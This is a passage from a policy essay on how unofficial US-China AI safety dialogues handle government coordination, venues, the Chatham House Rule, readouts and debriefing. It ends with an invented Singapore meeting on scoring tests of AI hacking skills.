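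Guest and colleagues also advise AI safety dialogues not to dwell on military uses, because that encourages people to think about winning. But several of the best-documented dialogues focus on military uses. The Brookings–Tsinghua series is about national security, and the CNAS paper is about testing weapons. Their participants know military secrets rather than training methods, so they have different information to protect.

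### Telling governments beforehand

Guest and colleagues think that organizers may keep some participants' names from the public, but that hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. An official who knows the agenda can warn an expert that an idea contradicts current policy, and is less likely to mistake the meeting for secret diplomacy.

American organizers do more than send an agenda. Besides the Pentagon briefings before the Thai meeting, they arrange many visits to serving officials. In March 2024, the delegations to the National Committee's security dialogue spent an afternoon at the US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii with its commander and other senior officers. In October 2025, the committee's delegation met a Chinese vice foreign minister and the American ambassador. The Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024* (2024) lists similar visits. According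 to Wheeler, Chinese participants have told Americans that they hold regular coordination sessions before meetings.

This contact makes it harder to present the experts as independent. David Edelman told the Brookings podcast in July 2026 that members of its dialogue "are not the government" and that governments have "total deniability". But Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* said that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams would "support both governments". Both descriptions can be true, since people outside government can offer officials useful ideas, but a suspicious reader in Washington or Beijing would quote the second as evidence that the experts are not independent.

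An organizer can reduce this problem by telling the other participants which offices received the agenda and by refusing to carry anonymous messages. If an official wants an idea tested, the American who raises it can say where it came from. That would have helped any Chinese listeners who didn't know where Sarah Beran's suggestions came from. But it would remove much of the deniability that officials value, and some of them would stop using the dialogue.

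Uneven coordination also creates mixed signals. A survey counted 269 Track 2 dialogues on all subjects in the Asia-Pacific region in 2008. Wheeler found that nobody inside or outside the American government regularly tracked the ones on security, and that many American experts at a workshop on these security dialogues that year had never met one another. Two American delegations could therefore unknowingly tell the same Chinese host different things, and the host could compare what they said. This evidence is old. There are far fewer AI dialogues, so one office could track them all if a government wanted it to.

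### Places, borders and telephones

Jones recommends a comfortable, easily reached place that seems neutral. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams meet in third countries, so the Americans don't have to take their laptops through a Chinese border inspection and the Chinese scholars don't have to go through an American one. The Safe AI Forum met in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, a private research organization, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

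Meeting in one of the two countries also has advantages. Roberts says Beijing gave the Americans direct access to interested Chinese officials, while Hawaii was less formal and divided the jet lag fairly. Participants who meet in Singapore lose the visits to ministries, and they are not out of either government's reach. Canada, for example, arrested Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States.

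Yao writes that after 2017, American visas became harder for Chinese participants to get, officials harassed several of them at airports, and those who got in faced new security restrictions. She says this made people worry about their personal safety and lose interest in coming. American officials may have seen these measures as sensible precautions against spying.

Organizers seldom publish rules about devices. Companies and universities commonly lend travellers a blank laptop and a spare phone, so that a thief or border officer finds no work files. This protects documents but not conversations. It is also inconvenient, and an empty phone may add to the suspicions of an officer who already distrusts the visitor.

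Organizers can avoid border crossings by meeting over video. The National Committee's security dialogue did so in 2021 and 2023, but both times the participants agreed that meeting in person was much more productive. People on a video call can't have dinner together, and they can't tell who is listening off camera.

### Speaking freely under the Chatham House Rule

Guest and colleagues recommend that the facilitator start a meeting by stating that everybody speaks only for themselves. This is easy to do and helps against mixed signals, but listeners still won't know which speakers' remarks were approved by their governments, so the facilitator has to keep asking. Jones describes a meeting at which each group thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The deadlock ended after he pointed this out.

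The Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was present. Guest and colleagues recommend a version of it because people speak more freely when nobody will quote them by name, and because a good proposal doesn't suffer if its author is unpopular. Under the Rule, an engineer from Beijing can admit that his company tests its models badly without being publicly named as the source.

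Outsiders, however, can't check what happened. A participant falsely accused of pushing Beijing's line could give his own account, but colleagues would have to break the Rule to back him up. The secrecy also benefits organizers when they claim that a meeting was frank and constructive. Guest and colleagues mention an alternative, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California on the risks of genetic engineering. Its main organizer, Paul Berg, invited journalists and thought their presence kept the conference from looking secretive.

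In practice, dialogues adapt the Rule. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes off-the-record talks, then lists the participants with their employers. The eight Americans included one insurance executive, so attributing a remark to "an American insurer" would have identified him. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing some names and acknowledging that there were other participants. Participants in the Thai meeting did roughly this when they spoke to DefenseScoop. Jack Shanahan spoke under his own name, a colleague spoke anonymously, and both asked the outlet to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

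The Chatham House Rule is only a promise, and people who break it usually just aren't invited back. That won't deter a participant whose government expects a report. A report without names would comply with the Rule, but the government would probably want the names too. The Rule also doesn't keep the discussion itself private. News of the request for Mythos got out of the closed meeting in Singapore, though without the speaker's name.

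### Notes, readouts and debriefing

Somebody has to write down what the group agreed, or each participant will go home with a different version. Roberts thanks four note-takers for a 2020 workshop that reviewed the Pentagon-funded talks. His history of the talks relies on private notes and on reports the organizers sent to their sponsor, which helped him describe what each side had argued many years earlier. But such records are also worth stealing, and people talk more carefully when they know a defence ministry will read a summary.

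A readout tells outsiders what happened, and organizers use several forms:

- The Pentagon-funded talks ended with a short news release that both sides had approved. It gave little away and told readers little.
- The National Committee's groups write a consensus agreement and share it with both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Track II Dialogues*. Officials in both capitals can then read the same words, instead of relying on one participant's memory.
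- Brookings and Tsinghua published their 2026 work on misuse as separate signed essays, so readers can see who holds which view.

A consensus text is the easiest kind of document to mistake for policy. The digital economy agreement of October 2025 recommended, among other things, that the two governments begin talks on compatible ways of testing AI and that neither attack the other's AI data centres. It repeatedly reports what "both sides" agreed, and although it describes the participants as former officials and experts, it does not say that they spoke only for themselves. Roberts is more careful, and states in his introduction that the views are personal and that nobody tried to reach a consensus even within each national team.

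Debriefing is the weakest step. Americans who took part in security dialogues told Wheeler that one of the main shortcomings was poor follow-up, both between meetings and in turning ideas into government action. A participant who debriefs by chatting with old colleagues over a beer informs one office, but officials in other offices may hear nothing.

Debriefing could also catch recruitment attempts, since a stranger's offer often arrives weeks later. Neither Guest and colleagues nor Guest and Williams cover recruitment, so organizers who follow both guides would still need to ask a security service or a company's security staff for advice, which could make the participants look like informants.

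### Two days in Singapore

This invented meeting shows how the steps fit together. An American non-profit and a Chinese university institute want to discuss how to evaluate the hacking skills of AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment considers tests for extreme risks a good starting point for the two governments, partly because testing in both countries is immature and largely unstandardized. A foundation pays for the American participants and the university pays for the Chinese participants, and the hosts disclose this in the invitation. They invite seven Americans, seven Chinese, two Singaporeans and two Indians.

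A lawyer checks the 18 names and employers. One Chinese researcher works at a laboratory on the US Entity List. The hosts limit everyone to published material so he can come without anyone needing an export licence. An American who tests models for an AI company gets her employer's permission to attend, on condition that she doesn't discuss anything unreleased.

Half of the draft agenda does not survive.

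| Draft topic | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model's best performance on hacking tasks | Removed | The same techniques would help an attacker. |
| Results for unreleased models | Removed | They would reveal what a company or country can do. |
| How companies guard their model weights | Removed | A thief could use the answers. |
| How to score a hacking test | Kept, using an older model with public weights | Anybody can already run the model. |
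| How to keep an AI agent inside a test environment | Kept, but limited to general rules | An escape could harm both countries. Details of a company's network stay out. |
| When to warn other countries about a test result | Kept | Nobody needs secret information to discuss it. |

Six weeks before the meeting, the American organizer sends the agenda and guest list to the State Department. The Chinese organizer sends them to the ministry that approves its foreign contacts, and each organizer tells the other that they have done this. A State Department official asks the American organizer to find out casually whether Beijing would accept a 48-hour warning rule. She offers to raise it as a question from Washington. The official decides to ask through the official channel instead.

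On the first morning, everybody leaves phones and laptops in a locker. The facilitator reminds the group that nobody represents a government. Two teams then read the same 20 published attempts by the older model to break into a practice network. The American team counts 9 successes, or 45%, and the Chinese team counts 13, or 65%. They disagree about four attempts in which the model stole a password but never reached the file it was supposed to find. If the teams had exchanged only the percentages, they might have thought they were looking at different models.

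At dinner, a Chinese participant asks the company tester which methods her team tried and abandoned. She says she can't discuss it and tells the organizer the next morning. The participant may just have been curious, so the organizer repeats the rule to the whole group without mentioning him.

On the second day a Chinese professor remarks that Beijing could live with a 72-hour warning rule. The facilitator asks whether this is a message or his own estimate. He says it is his own estimate, and the note-taker records it that way. The hosts send the following readout to both governments on the same day, and publish it a day later:

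> Eighteen people from four countries met in Singapore to discuss tests of AI systems' hacking skills. They spoke for themselves, and no government authorized their views. They used only published material. They propose that testers report separately how often a model gains access and how often it reaches its target. They disagreed about how soon a developer should warn other countries of a dangerous result. Eleven participants have agreed to be named.

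Three weeks later, one American gets an email from an unknown consultancy offering $1,500 for a short report on AI testing. He tells his employer and the organizer. The organizer asks the others and learns that two more have received the same email. None of the three replies, and nobody can tell whether the sender found them through the meeting.

The precautions kept the group from comparing current models, which officials in both capitals would most like to know about. The scoring proposal is still useful and did not require sharing secrets.

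### What remains

Rules cannot stop a participant who is determined to talk, and organizers cannot take back information once a rival has heard it. Background checks also fail against a published scholar who works for an intelligence service, so organizers can only limit what such a person hears.

Governments can end a dialogue however well its organizers behave. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that political crises have ended many official talks, and unofficial ones are vulnerable too. In 2018 the Chinese side postponed the Beijing nuclear meeting because of new American sanctions on part of China's armed forces, and that series never met in Beijing again. An accusation can be enough to stop contact, and exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories stopped in 1998 amid allegations of spying. A host country can also detain a visitor for reasons unrelated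 to the meeting.

The speaker's authority also remains uncertain. In the invented meeting, the professor honestly said that 72 hours was his own estimate, but the official who approved his trip may have mentioned that number to him a week earlier, hoping he would repeat it.
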